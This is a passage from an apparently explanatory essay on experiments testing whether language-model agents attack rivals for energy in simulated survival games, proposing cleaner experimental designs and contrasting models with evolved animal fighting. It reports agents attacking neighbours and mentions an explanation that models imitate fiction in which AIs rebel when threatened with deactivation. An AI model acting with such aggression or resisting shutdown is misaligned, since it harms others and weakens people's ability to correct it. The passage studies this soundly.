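| Value of the prize | The rival holds no energy, a little or a lot | No attacks when there is nothing to take |

Relative power deserves particular attention because it strongly influences fighting in animals. Masumori and Ikegami gave both agents equal energy, and Payne's two powers differed in their leaders as well as their weapons, so neither experiment isolated the effect of relative power. An agent tested only while weak might behave differently when strong.

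Some newer designs would allow cleaner comparisons. The grid world in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) has food that regrows at a set rate, and its prompts give no advice on strategy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) takes comparable scenarios and adds sentences that present a threat as existential or draw attention to particular nuclear options.

Researchers should also combine the changes, because scarcity might lead to attacks only when the agent is stronger than its rival. Two levels of each of the four factors give 16 combinations. With 300 runs of each, a combination that produced no attacks would probably have a true rate below 1%.

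Researchers need to test the effect of wording separately, which they can do by changing the story while keeping the payoffs fixed, and then the reverse. If attacks change with the story but not with the payoffs, the model is responding to its situation but not to what aggression would gain. GPT-4o's response to the added sentence about a game, if it was real, was of this kind, since the sentence didn't change the energy at stake.

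### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A male beetle's switchpoint exists because males with poorly placed switchpoints left fewer descendants. Language models have no such history of selection. When agents "reproduced" in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, they only added more agents run by the same model, so the model did not evolve. *The Energy Society* (2026), another simulation of scarcity, uses "survival" explicitly as an analogy for an agent's continued operation, which ends when the agent uses up its token budget, the amount of text it can process.

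V and C are therefore harder to interpret for a language model than for an animal. For an animal they stand for expected offspring, but for a model they may come from its training, the prompt or both. A researcher who sets the payoffs in a game can't assume that the model values them as stated. The five models that never attacked a neighbour for its energy evidently either didn't value the energy as stated or gave more weight to something else.

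Learning from human text also complicates LeCun's argument, because a model that did not evolve can still reproduce evolved human behaviour that people have described. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing contains a lot of reasoning about survival and that models learn it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic offers a related explanation, that models repeat science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel when threatened with deactivation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither report tests its explanation by training similar models with and without such text.

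If these explanations are right, a model might attack when it has nothing to gain, because the situation resembles one in which characters usually attack. It might also stay peaceful when attacking would benefit it, because its training included many examples of restraint.
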